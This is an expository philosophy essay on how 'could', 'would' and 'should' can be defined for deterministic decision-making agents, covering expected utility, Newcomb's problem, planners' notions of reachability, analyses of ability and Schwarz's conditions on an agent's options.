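# Could, Would and Should in Decision-Theoretic Agents

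## Options, predictions and values in a single choice

Decision theory studies how agents choose between alternatives and how they ought to choose. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. In the standard picture, there are several things the agent *could* do, each *would* have some outcome if the agent did it, and the agent *should* do the one with the best prospects.

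The words "could", "would" and "should" are easy to use but much harder to define for a physical system that will do exactly one thing. Philosophers have worked on the question for decades, mostly as separate problems about options, "ought", and counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if some condition, which may be false, were met. A second discussion started online with Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) and Anna Salamon (2009), who write about artificial intelligence and asked how to build these three labels into a machine, and out of what.

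### An umbrella and three lists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone planning a long walk who has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. She would rather not carry it on a dry day, but she would rather have it if it rains. Three lists are enough to describe her problem.

The options are the alternatives she compares: take the umbrella, or leave it at home.

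She also predicts what each option would lead to. If she takes the umbrella, she will be dry and encumbered whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she will get wet if it rains, and otherwise she will be dry and unencumbered. Her *credence* in rain, or degree of belief that it will rain, is 0.6. Credences range from 0 to 1 and obey the rules of probability, so her credence in a dry day has to be 0.4.

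Her values are the last part of the choice. A *utility* is a number that measures how much she values an outcome, meaning a result she cares about. She assigns 10 to being dry and unencumbered, 5 to being dry and encumbered, and 0 to being wet.

The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent does A. Most disputes about "would" are about the subscript A. The sums for the walker are short.

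| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Five is more than four, so she should take the umbrella. "Could" belongs to the list of options and "would" to the list of predictions. She works out "should" by applying her values to the predictions.

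Changing any one of the lists can change the answer. Suppose the forecast improves and her credence in rain drops to 0.4. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and she should leave it. The two options tie at a credence of 0.5. Or suppose the forecast and her tastes are as they were at first, but the umbrella is at the office. Her only option is then to go without it, which is worth 4. If she also had a raincoat that would keep her dry but a little too warm, an outcome she values at 7, she should wear it. This is why someone who knew all of an agent's credences and utilities still could not predict what it will do without also knowing its options, as Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice*.

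Changing the utilities can change the walker's best choice even if she still ranks the outcomes in the same order. Suppose the probability of rain stays at 0.6, but the three utilities change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

Changing the utilities can change the choice even if their order stays the same, because utilities measure distances as well as order. The usual way to measure these distances, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask about lotteries. On the original numbers, being dry and encumbered is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker would swap it for a gamble on the other two only if the gamble gave her at least an even chance of the best. On the new numbers it is a third of the way up, so a one-in-three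 chance is enough. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so she should take the umbrella on the original numbers and leave it on the new ones. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, so doubling all the utilities or adding seven to each never changes which option ranks highest.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The umbrella table relies on an unstated account of what an act is. Two accounts dominate the field, and they place "could" and "would" in quite different parts of the decision model.

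In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) explains his model with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth, unbroken egg may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, but wastes the other five eggs and leaves no omelette if it is rotten. Using the saucer gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, but the cook has to wash the saucer either way. Throwing the egg away guarantees a five-egg omelette, but wastes the sixth egg if it was good.

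The *state* of the world is a description of everything relevant that the agent is uncertain about, here whether the egg is good or rotten. For Savage, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that assigns a six-egg omelette to "good" and a ruined bowl to "rotten". The expected utility of an act f is Σ u(f(s)) × P(s), where s runs over the states and P(s) is the agent's credence in s.

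This leaves no separate place for "would", because specifying an act already specifies what it would lead to in every state. Savage considers a cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. He gives the cook's world four states rather than two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. This works by turning every doubt about what an act would do into a doubt about what the world is like, so someone has to put all the knowledge of consequences into the table before the calculation starts.

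Savage's "could" is odd in the opposite way, because it covers far too much. He proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, with a single set of credences. His proof requires the agent to have preferences over *every* function from states to outcomes, including many that no one could carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

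The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, writing in 1965, dropped the division between acts, states and outcomes. In his model all three are propositions, which one can think of as sets of ways the world might be. "I take the umbrella" is a proposition, just like "it rains". The only special thing about it is that the agent has the power to make it true. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways in which p could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is given p:

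Des(p) = Σ Des(p_i) × P(p_i | p)

To use this formula, the walker needs credences about her own behaviour. Say she is 0.7 confident that she will take the umbrella and 0.3 confident that she will leave it. The 0.3 is made up of 0.18 for leaving it and rain, and 0.12 for leaving it and no rain. The probability of rain given that she leaves it is therefore 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6, and the formula gives leaving the umbrella a value of 4, as before.

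The two formulas agree here because whether she takes the umbrella doesn't affect how likely rain is. Savage's formula requires states whose probabilities don't depend on the act. A smoker deciding whether to quit would naturally sort the states by how long she will live, but that depends on her decision, so she has to find other states, such as how her body tends to react to smoke. With Jeffrey's formula she can use lifespans as the states, because the probabilities are already conditional on the act.

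Wolfgang Spohn (1977) and Isaac Levi (1991) object to the credences about one's own acts in Jeffrey's model. They argue that someone freely deciding whether to do A should not consult her beliefs about whether she will do A. If they are right, the walker's credence of 0.3 does not exist, and neither does any fraction with it as the denominator. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) disagree in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent is part of the physical world and can think "I will do X", so a model of its beliefs should be able to include that thought. They call this requirement richness. Their second requirement, austerity, is that the model should leave out whatever the agent is certain cannot happen. Savage's model meets neither requirement. Jeffrey's does much better, though austerity causes some trouble, discussed later.

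### Could/would/should algorithms

Savage and Jeffrey start from an agent's preferences and ask what credences and utilities would fit them. Salamon started from the machinery. In 2009 she gave the name *could/would/should algorithm*, or CSA, to any algorithm that chooses its action by going through a list of alternatives, estimating the payoff it would get from each, and picking the action with the highest estimate. Specifying one takes two ingredients:

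- a list of actions a1, a2, …, an, labelled as things the agent could do;
- for each action ai a number U(ai), labelled as the expected payoff that would follow if the agent did it.

The algorithm has to search the numbers for the largest, and the result of the search has to set off the corresponding action. The walker is running a CSA if she really does think of two options, arrive at something like 5 and 4, and reach for the umbrella because of the 5. (Salamon's payoffs are expected utilities, so each one already blends a prediction with a value.)

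It takes very little to satisfy this definition. Suppose a program has a list of actions, each with a number: hop on one leg, 3; whistle, 7; recite the alphabet, 2. If the program reads the list, finds the 7 and whistles, it is a CSA, even if someone made up all three numbers and whistling does not benefit it. The list can even include actions the program cannot perform. "Stop the rain, 1" could stay there indefinitely, because the program never selects it and so never has to carry it out.

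So the definition specifies how the labels are used but not what makes them good. A chess player's sense of what would happen if she moved the knight is presumably better than the whistler's 7, but we still need to know what makes it better and how to write a program whose estimates are better in that way. A further question is why anyone would want a machine of this kind, given that rivers and thermostats change the world without any list of alternatives.

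### The puzzle of the action not taken

Salamon rejects the obvious view that good labels are true ones. On that view, the chess player's labels are good because she really could move the knight and has correctly worked out what would happen if she did. Salamon's reason for rejecting this view is the central puzzle about CSAs.

A computer running a CSA is a physical system, and she takes it to be deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything it does. Some of its movements look to us like examining alternatives, and a later one looks like taking an action, but there is only one sequence of movements. Suppose that sequence will end with a1. When the algorithm computes U(a2), it is working out what would happen if the agent took a2, but given the past and the laws, the agent cannot take a2. If we take the question literally, a defensible answer is that the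 laws of physics would have broken, which doesn't help the agent choose. The agent needs another meaning for "if I take a2", one that lets it combine an act it will never perform with its other beliefs to make a sensible prediction.

The puzzle remains even though the agent does not yet know which action it will take. While it is deliberating, a2 does not contradict anything it knows, so it can reasonably ask what would happen if it took a2. This probably explains why nobody feels the puzzle while packing for a walk. But to answer the question, the agent must still determine which of its other beliefs to keep and which to revise when it supposes that it takes a2.

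Another reply points to ordinary programs, such as one that evaluates a function at −1, 0 and 10 and returns the input that scores highest. The program was always going to return that input, yet computing the other two values involved nothing impossible. But someone gave the program its function. If an agent has to derive the function from its own model of the world, that model includes the agent and the mechanism that is about to produce a1, so the puzzle returns.

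In Jeffrey's model, the puzzle shows up as a division by zero. If the agent is certain that it will take a1, its credence in a2 is 0, and so is its credence in a2 together with any outcome. The probability of an outcome given a2 is then 0 / 0, which is undefined. Austerity, applied strictly, removes a2 from the model, so an agent that knew itself well enough would have nothing left to compare. Savage's table still has a row for a2, because his agent has no credences about its own acts and the question of whether a row is possible never comes up. That looks to me more like avoiding the puzzle than solving it.

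### Two uses of "would", and Newcomb's problem

"Would" also has two uses that are easy to confuse. "If she left the umbrella at home, she would get wet" describes what would follow an action. "If the sky were black, she would take the umbrella" describes what the agent herself would do. The walker needs the first kind of information to choose well, whereas someone else would need the second to predict her choice. Evidence about rain and cloth supports the first claim, while the second requires evidence about her habits, beliefs and desires, so a person can know a lot about umbrellas and still be bad at predicting her own behaviour.

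This hardly matters on a walk, because the weather does not depend on what anyone expects the walker to do. In Newcomb's problem, however, the contents of one of the boxes depend on a prediction of what the agent will choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Robert Nozick's 1969 essay introduced it to philosophers.

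An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The boxes are now shut, and nothing the agent does will change their contents. The predictor is very accurate, with forecasts that are 90% accurate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version and 99% accurate in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019).

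| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor has already judged what the agent would do, and that judgment determined how much money is in the boxes. The agent now has to work out what would follow from taking one box or two.

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree on the options, the four payoffs, and that more money is better. They disagree about the credences at the top of the columns. Causal decision theorists value an option by what it would bring about, and they use the same pair of credences for both rows. Evidential decision theorists use a different pair for each row, because they value an option by what the agent should expect on learning that it takes that option.

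## "Could" as what a search can reach and what an agent is able to do

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is a deterministic machine that is bound to take both boxes. If one-boxing is still one of its options, something other than physical possibility must make it an option.

### How a planner marks its map

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, looks for that reason in how the earliest planning programs worked. A programmer gives such a program a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions with their effects. The program then searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. One simple method is *forward chaining*, in which the program keeps a growing collection of the situations it has found a way to get to and marks each one as *reachable*.

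Suppose the walker from the umbrella example is at the gate of a park and wants to get to a café. Paths lead from the gate to a pond and to a hill, from the pond to a boathouse, and from the hill to the café. The pond has an island with no bridge.

| Round | Newly marked as reachable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | gate | she is already there |
| 1 | pond, hill | a path leads to each from the gate |
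| 2 | boathouse, café | paths lead to them from the pond and the hill |

The search has now found a plan to climb the hill and carry on to the café. It has also marked the boathouse. The walker has no reason to go there and won't, but she could, because a chain of actions leads there. The island stays unmarked however long the search runs, so she could not walk to it.

The marks spread from one place to the next, starting from *basic actions*, which the program can perform without doing anything else first. It marks all of these as reachable from the outset. It treats setting off along the hill path as a basic action, so it never searches for a way to do it. In Yudkowsky's example, you can break a window because you can throw a rock and the rock would break it, but you need no further search to conclude that you can throw the rock.

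A planner can also rule out many situations at once. Suppose someone has to cover one of three boards with dominoes, and each board has 24 squares. She colours the squares grey and yellow so that neighbours always differ, so every domino must cover one square of each colour. Two of the boards have more squares of one colour than the other. She can rule out both without laying a domino, because no arrangement of dominoes could cover either board.

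On this account, "I could do X" means roughly that the speaker has found a chain of actions that would lead to X. A reader commenting on *Possibility and Could-ness* objected that this makes our options depend on our search algorithms. An efficient search skips most possibilities. Hardly anyone at a cliff edge considers jumping off in a clown suit, though we would still call it possible. A slow, exhaustive search would also seem to give an agent more options than a fast one. The easiest repair is to ask whether a suitable chain of actions exists, whether or not anyone has found it, but then "could" no longer depends only on what goes on in the agent's head.

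### The man at the edge of the cliff

Yudkowsky tests the account on a man standing at the edge of a cliff who does not want to die. Because of how his brain works, he will never choose to jump, so it is physically impossible that he will hit the ground. He still could jump, because jumping is one of his basic actions and he would go over the edge if he chose to do it.

"He could jump" and "it is impossible that he will" can both be true, because the first is about what would follow if he chose to jump and the second is about whether he will make that choice. His ability to jump depends on the laws of physics being reliable, not on a gap in them, since without reliable laws his choice would not control what his legs do.

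This may look like a trick. Another reader's comment compares the man to Mars. Someone who knows no celestial mechanics might think Mars could be anywhere on its orbit tonight. After learning some, he could insist that Mars could still be anywhere *if it wanted to*, but this would only mean that Mars would be somewhere else if it were different.

The comparison with Mars fails because the planet's orbit does not depend on any desires. Schwarz illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, while a hiker at a junction will turn left or right depending on her beliefs and desires and how she combines them to reach a decision. The man on the cliff is like the hiker because his staying put depends on what he wants, even though his desires will never change.

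"Could" has a second use, which reports uncertainty. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that the speaker gives a heart attack some probability, not that she could have one whenever she liked. The man on the cliff, by contrast, can be practically certain that he will not jump and still be right that he could. The two uses are easy to mix up because they overlap during deliberation. An agent that is still comparing its actions has not ruled any of them out, so it gives each at least a small probability. Once it has decided, it can lower the probabilities of the other actions to almost nothing, but they remain just as reachable.

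### "I can, but I won't"

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had defined "can" for deterministic machines almost forty years earlier, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The paper treats the world as a set of simple machines that send each other signals. Each machine's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can do, we cut the wires coming out of it and send our own signals to the other machines in their place. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would eventually produce it.

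Their example has three machines, all starting in state 0. Machine 2 adds up what the other two send it:

a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2 × s₃(t)

Here a₂(t) is the state of machine 2 at time t, and the non-negative whole numbers s₁ and s₃ are the signals from machines 1 and 3. Machine 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step. Machine 3 always sends 0. Machine 2 therefore goes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1.

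If we cut the wire from machine 1 and sent a 1 down it at the first step, machine 2 would move to state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, although it never will. Machine 3 can't, because whatever it sends at the first step, the 2 from machine 1 arrives at the same time, and machine 2 skips past state 1 and never comes back down.

McCarthy (2000) sums up the position of a machine like this as "I can, but I won't", which he credits to his daughter Sarah, aged four. He also gives a short logical version, in which Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if the agent did a in situation s:

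- If a is possible in s, the agent can reach Result(a, s).
- If the agent can reach Result(a, s), and everything else it can reach is worse, it should do a.
- If the agent can reach Result(a, s), and Result(b, s) is worse, it will not do b.

An agent that reasons with these rules can conclude both that b is possible and that it will not do b. The rules include all three of Salamon's labels, with "would" contained in Result.

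The definition by cutting wires gives different answers depending on where we cut, and McCarthy and Hayes try several places in a human being. If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where the nerves reach the muscles, he can't do that, because his muscles are too weak, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned to. If we cut deeper still, between the part of him that makes decisions and the part that knows facts and carries the decisions out, he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. If we went on until he could do only what he actually does, the word "can" would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best notion of "can", and that people use different ones for different purposes.

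The answers also depend on how we divide the world into machines. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who looks at a meeting and sees one machine made of all the heads and another made of all the bodies. They argue that our usual division is better because each head interacts far more closely with its own body than with the other heads. They also estimate that very few systems can be split into two parts with only a few signals passing between them, so a system that can be split this way once is unlikely to have a second, different split. This makes the choice of parts less arbitrary than it looks, but it doesn't settle how to divide a person into parts.

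The meaning of "can" also depends on whether the agent may respond to signals from the world. Suppose a chess player faces an unpredictable opponent. "She can win" might mean that one fixed list of moves would win whatever the opponent did, which is hardly ever true. Or it might mean that some player in her place, responding to each of the opponent's moves, would always win. McCarthy and Hayes allow both readings. In both, what she can do depends on her position in the world and not on how good she is at chess.

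This "can" is much broader than Yudkowsky's because it applies to anything with an output, including a program that never considers an alternative. McCarthy's example in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) is a noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every move in a table. If we cut its output wire, it can make any legal move in this sense, but it compares nothing and marks nothing as reachable. The program is also a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can write a decision algorithm that outputs only the one action it was always going to output. His claim is safer if we restrict it to agents that must work out for themselves which action is best.

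### Would she if she tried?

Yudkowsky's "if I wanted" closely resembles what philosophers call the *conditional analysis* of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a version in which someone has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. David Hume proposed something similar in 1748. The conditional analysis appeals to people who think that free will is compatible with determinism, because "she would if she tried" can be true of someone who was always going to do something else.

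Most philosophers now think the analysis is wrong. The best-known counterexample is Keith Lehrer's, from 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of small red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to, so he is unable to take one. An unconscious person is another counterexample. If she tried to stand up, she would presumably succeed, since she would have to be awake to try, but she cannot stand up now.

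The conditional analysis can also wrongly imply that someone was unable to do something. Suppose a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, because she did try, but most people would say that she was able to. One reply is that "able" can refer either to a general ability or to what someone can do on a particular occasion. A trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court has a general ability to serve, but she can't serve right now. Similarly, the golfer has the general ability to sink such putts, and the conditional analysis may only be about what someone can do on a particular occasion. That reply seems fair, and an agent's options also concern a particular occasion. But it doesn't solve the problem of the phobic or the unconscious person.

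Donald Davidson tried replacing the choice with its causes. He proposed that someone can do a thing intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the phobic's problem then arises one step earlier, because he is incapable of having the desire. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz, 2021) defends a version of the conditional analysis that also requires an agent's free actions to fit her personality.

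Schwarz defines "can" for use in decision theory. An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is *available* if some possible variation of her beliefs and desires would lead to it. He includes the decision because a simpler definition, on which she can do whatever some change in her psychological state would bring about, implies that she can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Believing it is itself a psychological state, but nobody can take up a belief like that at will.

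Unlike the conditional analysis, this account doesn't require a decision *to do that thing*. A person can eat a blueberry without knowing what kind of berry is in front of her, because she can decide to eat the berry. Likewise, McCarthy's man can dial the President's number, because he could decide to dial those digits. This doesn't settle whether the act should appear among his options under the description "dial the President's number".

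The definition also handles the unconscious person better. No change to her beliefs and desires would lead to a decision while she is unconscious, so she has no available decisions. The phobic is a harder case. Schwarz leaves open whether, for someone with severe arachnophobia, wanting to touch the spider is a *possible* variation of her desires.

### Whether "could" has come back in

If wanting to touch the spider counts as possible, then by the definition she can touch it, and Lehrer's counterexample applies again. If it doesn't count as possible, the obvious reason is that she can't want to touch it. That would be circular, because "can" is what the definition was meant to explain.

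One way out is to vary only the numbers the agent compares. The man on the cliff would jump if jumping came out best, for example if his child were drowning in deep water below. The phobic's case depends on how his phobia works. If it is just a huge negative utility attached to red sweets, he could take one, just as the man on the cliff could jump. If the phobia would stop him even when taking a sweet came out far ahead, he can't take one. In Salamon's terms, an action belongs on the list if the agent would do it whenever it had the highest number. This test removes "stop the rain" from the list in the earlier example without using the word "can", but it still uses "would" and applies it to the agent's own machinery.

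*Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, by Kearl and Wallace, describes a different account that David Lewis left in notes. On Lewis's view, you can do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is anything that would still prevent you if things were slightly different. A strong preference can be an obstacle when the reasons against acting are overwhelming, as in "I can't, I'd go to jail". By that standard, the man on the cliff probably can't jump. People do talk like this, but this notion of "can" is awkward for a theory of choice, because an agent finds out that the reasons against jumping are overwhelming by considering it as an option.

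Kearl and Wallace think the whole family of accounts has a deeper problem. Each account explains complicated abilities in terms of simpler ones. The golfer can make the shot because she can aim to the right of the tree, and aiming there would sink the ball. But the account either leaves her ability to aim, or to try to aim, unexplained, or it makes trying so easy that everyone can always do it. Every reductive account so far has had this kind of trouble, and Kearl and Wallace expect future ones to have it too.

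Their targets are philosophers, but the criticism also applies to the planner, which does no search before marking its basic actions as reachable. How much this matters depends on what we want to explain. A programmer who wants to know why the planner marks the café as reachable needs only the list of basic actions and the rule for spreading the marks. The program would run the same way with any other label in place of "reachable". But the list doesn't explain what it is to be *able* to set off along the path.

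McCarthy and Hayes come closest to defining "can" without relying on an unexplained "can". Their definition needs only a wire and a range of signals to put on it, regardless of whether the machine is able to send them. As a result, it sometimes gives absurd answers, such as that a man can jump over a building. Moving the cut inward removes them, but we choose where to stop by checking the results against what we already think people can do.

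### Alternatives at the level of agents

The philosopher Christian List (2011) defends a stronger claim, that a deterministic agent really does have several possible futures. He distinguishes what is possible given the full physical state of the world from what is possible given the state of an agent and her surroundings. The agent-level description is much coarser, so many different physical states fit it.

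Suppose the hiker is at the junction, tired, and undecided. Two physical states, x and y, fit this description and differ only in a few molecules in her brain. By the laws of physics, she turns left if she is in x and right if she is in y. Each physical state has one possible future, so determinism is true. But the state "at the junction, tired, and undecided" can lead to either turn, so in List's terms both turns are *agentially possible*.

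An obvious objection is that the coarse description only leaves out some of the facts. If the hiker is in fact in state x, for example, she is going to turn left. A tossed coin's future would also look open if we didn't mention how fast it was spinning. List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that the coarse description is justified by the explanations it makes possible. Economics, history, the law and everyday psychology all explain behaviour by treating people as choosing between alternatives, and we would lose those explanations if we replaced this description with physics. He takes their success as evidence that the alternatives are real.

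Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, replies with a probabilistic model based on assumptions List's approach is committed to. In that model, physical determinism also makes it impossible to do otherwise at the level of the agent. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, also questions List's view but agrees that free will is compatible with determinism. Knowles relies instead on the fact that what counts as possible varies with context.

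Even if List is right, agential possibility may not give an agent the set of options it needs. Suppose the agent-level description of the man on the cliff includes everything he believes and wants. Then no physical state may both fit that description and lead to a jump. List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other", and thinks that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. So whether an agent could have acted otherwise seems to depend on how much of its psychology we hold fixed, much as McCarthy's answers depend on where we cut the system.

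### When the marks are wrong

Yudkowsky argues that possibility is in the mind, just as the probability of heads is once a coin has landed. He asks what arrangement of particles could make it true that a table with three apples on it could have had four. In response, one commenter described a table wired to a bomb that will go off if anyone adds any weight, so that there could not be four apples on it, whatever anyone thinks.

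An agent's marks can be wrong in the same way. If a landslide has blocked the hill path, the walker's search will still mark the café as reachable, and she will feel that she could go there. Kearl and Wallace describe a case in which the agent is mistaken about herself. Mari has the phobia of red sweets, but her therapist has misled her into thinking she doesn't. Taking one seems to her like any other option, but she still can't do it. So reachability in the planner's sense explains why an agent thinks it could do something, and why determinism does not make that thought go away, but it does not explain what makes the thought true.

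In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts that the feeling of freedom can be mistaken, as it would be in a locked cell. He considers it accurate when he can carry out any of several actions without interference, does not yet know which he will take, and is judging their consequences by his own emotions and morals. But the first condition relies on the word "can", so it does not explain what it means to be able to carry out an action.

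The wire-cutting test suggests a better answer. If taking the hill path would get the walker to the café, she is right that she could reach it. That condition can hold even if she never leaves the gate, and it fails after the landslide no matter how free she feels.

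## How an agent's options must be described

Even if McCarthy's man can dial the President's number, it would be odd to list the act among his options as "dialing the President's number", because he doesn't know which digits to press. His abilities determine which acts are open to him. But expected utility belongs to *descriptions* of acts, and a true description can still make the expected utility calculation go wrong.

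Schwarz illustrates this with someone who finds a shrub on a Sunday walk and wonders whether to try its fruit. The berries are blueberries, but for all she knows they come from the tutsan, which is poisonous. If she eats one, she eats a berry, eats a blueberry, and eats a berry on a Sunday. Schwarz treats these as three descriptions of a single act. The walker can perform that act, so each describes something she can do.

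Suppose her credence that they are blueberries is only 0.2. Eating a blueberry has a utility of 10 for her, poisoning has −100, and walking on has 0.

| Description | Blueberry outcome | Poison outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a berry from the shrub | 0.2 × 10 | 0.8 × −100 | −78 |
| Eat a blueberry | 1 × 10 | 0 × −100 | 10 |
| Walk on | – | – | 0 |

In both causal and evidential decision theory, the chance of tutsan poisoning is zero on the supposition that she eats a blueberry, so the risk doesn't lower that option's expected utility. If "eat a blueberry" is one of her options, both theories therefore recommend that she eat a berry she thinks is probably poisonous.

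A bad description can also make an option look better because of facts the agent cannot affect. Schwarz is nearly certain that he can raise his arms, but his muscles might have stopped working. Suppose his credence that he is paralysed is 0.001, paralysis has a utility of −10,000, and raising his arms is a small nuisance with a utility of −1. If he keeps his arms down, he may be paralysed, so that option has an expected utility of −10 at best. "I raise my arms" can only be true if he is not paralysed, so it has an expected utility of −1 and ranks higher. But wanting not to be paralysed gives him no reason to raise his arms.

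David Lewis's 1981 definition of options has the same problem. Lewis took an agent's options to be the most detailed descriptions of her present action that she can make true at will, and he assumed that these would cover every possibility without overlapping. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that anyone who can raise her hand can also make true the more detailed description that she raises her hand *and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon*. In a quiz where raising a hand is a bet that Caesar crossed, an option with that description cannot lose. Worse, all her options will include the crossing, so they will not cover the possibility that he did not cross. A follow-up post, *What are our options? (again)*, concludes that Lewis's definition often leaves an agent with no options.

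Schwarz's first repair was to ban any option that entails a truth the agent can neither change nor be certain of. This bans too much. "I raise my hand" entails "I raise my hand or Caesar crossed the Rubicon". Because Caesar did cross, the agent cannot make this disjunction false, and if she is unsure of her history, she cannot be certain of it either. The rule therefore excludes raising her hand and, by the same reasoning, every other option.

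### Five conditions and a marksman

By 2020 Schwarz had five conditions to work with. He follows Jeffrey in treating options as propositions.

| Condition | What it requires | A list that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent can make each option true. | A hiker at a junction has "lift off into the sky" on her list. |
| Cover | For anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would make it true if she chose it. | The list has "turn left" but nothing that would take her right. |
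| Maximality | No option entails another option. | The list has "raise a hand" as well as "raise the left hand". |
| Modal Certainty | The agent is certain that she can make each option true. | The list has "eat a blueberry", and she is unsure what is on the shrub. |
| Deliberational Certainty | The agent could rationally become certain of each option just by deciding. | The list has "eat the blueberry", and she cannot tell which of two berries that is. |

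Schwarz offers the first three because they are intuitively appealing and does not claim to prove them. Without Ability, a hiker who would love to fly would count as irrational for walking.

Maximality matters because vague options can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose someone will get a reward if she closes her eyes unintentionally and a punishment if she closes them on purpose. She sensibly decides to keep them open. If they do close, it will therefore probably be by accident, so "close my eyes" has a high expected utility. But she can only choose to close them on purpose, which would bring the punishment. Maximality removes the vague option when "close my eyes intentionally" is also on the list.

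The difference between the two certainty conditions is clearest when an agent chooses between two berries. She knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that some decision open to her would lead to her eating the blueberry, so "eat the blueberry" satisfies Modal Certainty. It fails Deliberational Certainty because, even after making up her mind, she will not know which berry she has picked.

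Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, argues that an agent must be certain it can take each of its options. In Mullen's example, two levers each pay $100 when pulled, but the second sometimes jams. If the options are "pull the first" and "pull the second", they tie at $100, because each is valued on the assumption that its lever moves. But you should obviously pull the first. This holds even if the chance of a jam is one in a hundred, so Mullen requires certainty and not just strong belief.

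Jeffrey's example of a marksman brings the conditions into conflict. An expert marksman aiming at a distant target holds himself in a way that depends on what he knows about the wind and his rifle. He can adjust his position so finely that he is in effect choosing between thousands of settings of his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each setting. Modal Certainty then requires thousands of different propositions that he is certain he can make true, but he doesn't have that many. If somebody offered him a prize for putting his joints in one precise configuration, he would not know how to win it, and nobody would call him irrational for failing to.

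Schwarz thinks the marksman chooses a particular way of aiming, and doesn't just choose to aim at the target and leave the rest to his nervous system. The marksman has reasons for pointing the rifle a little to the left, such as a change in the wind. It doesn't matter whether he puts those reasons into words, because decision theory is not a theory of what goes through people's minds.

Cover requires descriptions detailed enough to distinguish every act from similar ones, but the certainty conditions require descriptions weak enough that nothing could prove them wrong. It is hard for even a short list of options to meet the second requirement, because "I turn left" is a claim about the world, and a careful agent can always imagine misleading evidence against it. Ability is a further difficulty, because what an agent can do depends on ice, muscles and passing traffic, and she may be wrong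 about all of them.

### Trying, and failing to try

When a lever might be jammed, analysts who advise on real decisions typically describe the option as "try to pull the lever" instead of "pull the lever". *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002) examines how far this solves the problem. Action omnipotence is the assumption that agents never fail to do what they choose.

Suppose you would enjoy a film more than an evening with a book, but you can only get to the cinema by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected utility of *going to the film* is an average over what happens if you go, so it ignores the possible strike. The same problem arises with simple movements. Suppose someone will pay you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is numb from an injection that may not have worn off by then. *Wiggling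 the right finger* is worth $100 however unlikely you are to manage it. *Trying to wiggle the right finger* is worth $100 times the chance of success, so it beats wiggling the left finger only if that chance is above one in ten. The second calculation is clearly better because it accounts for the chance of failure.

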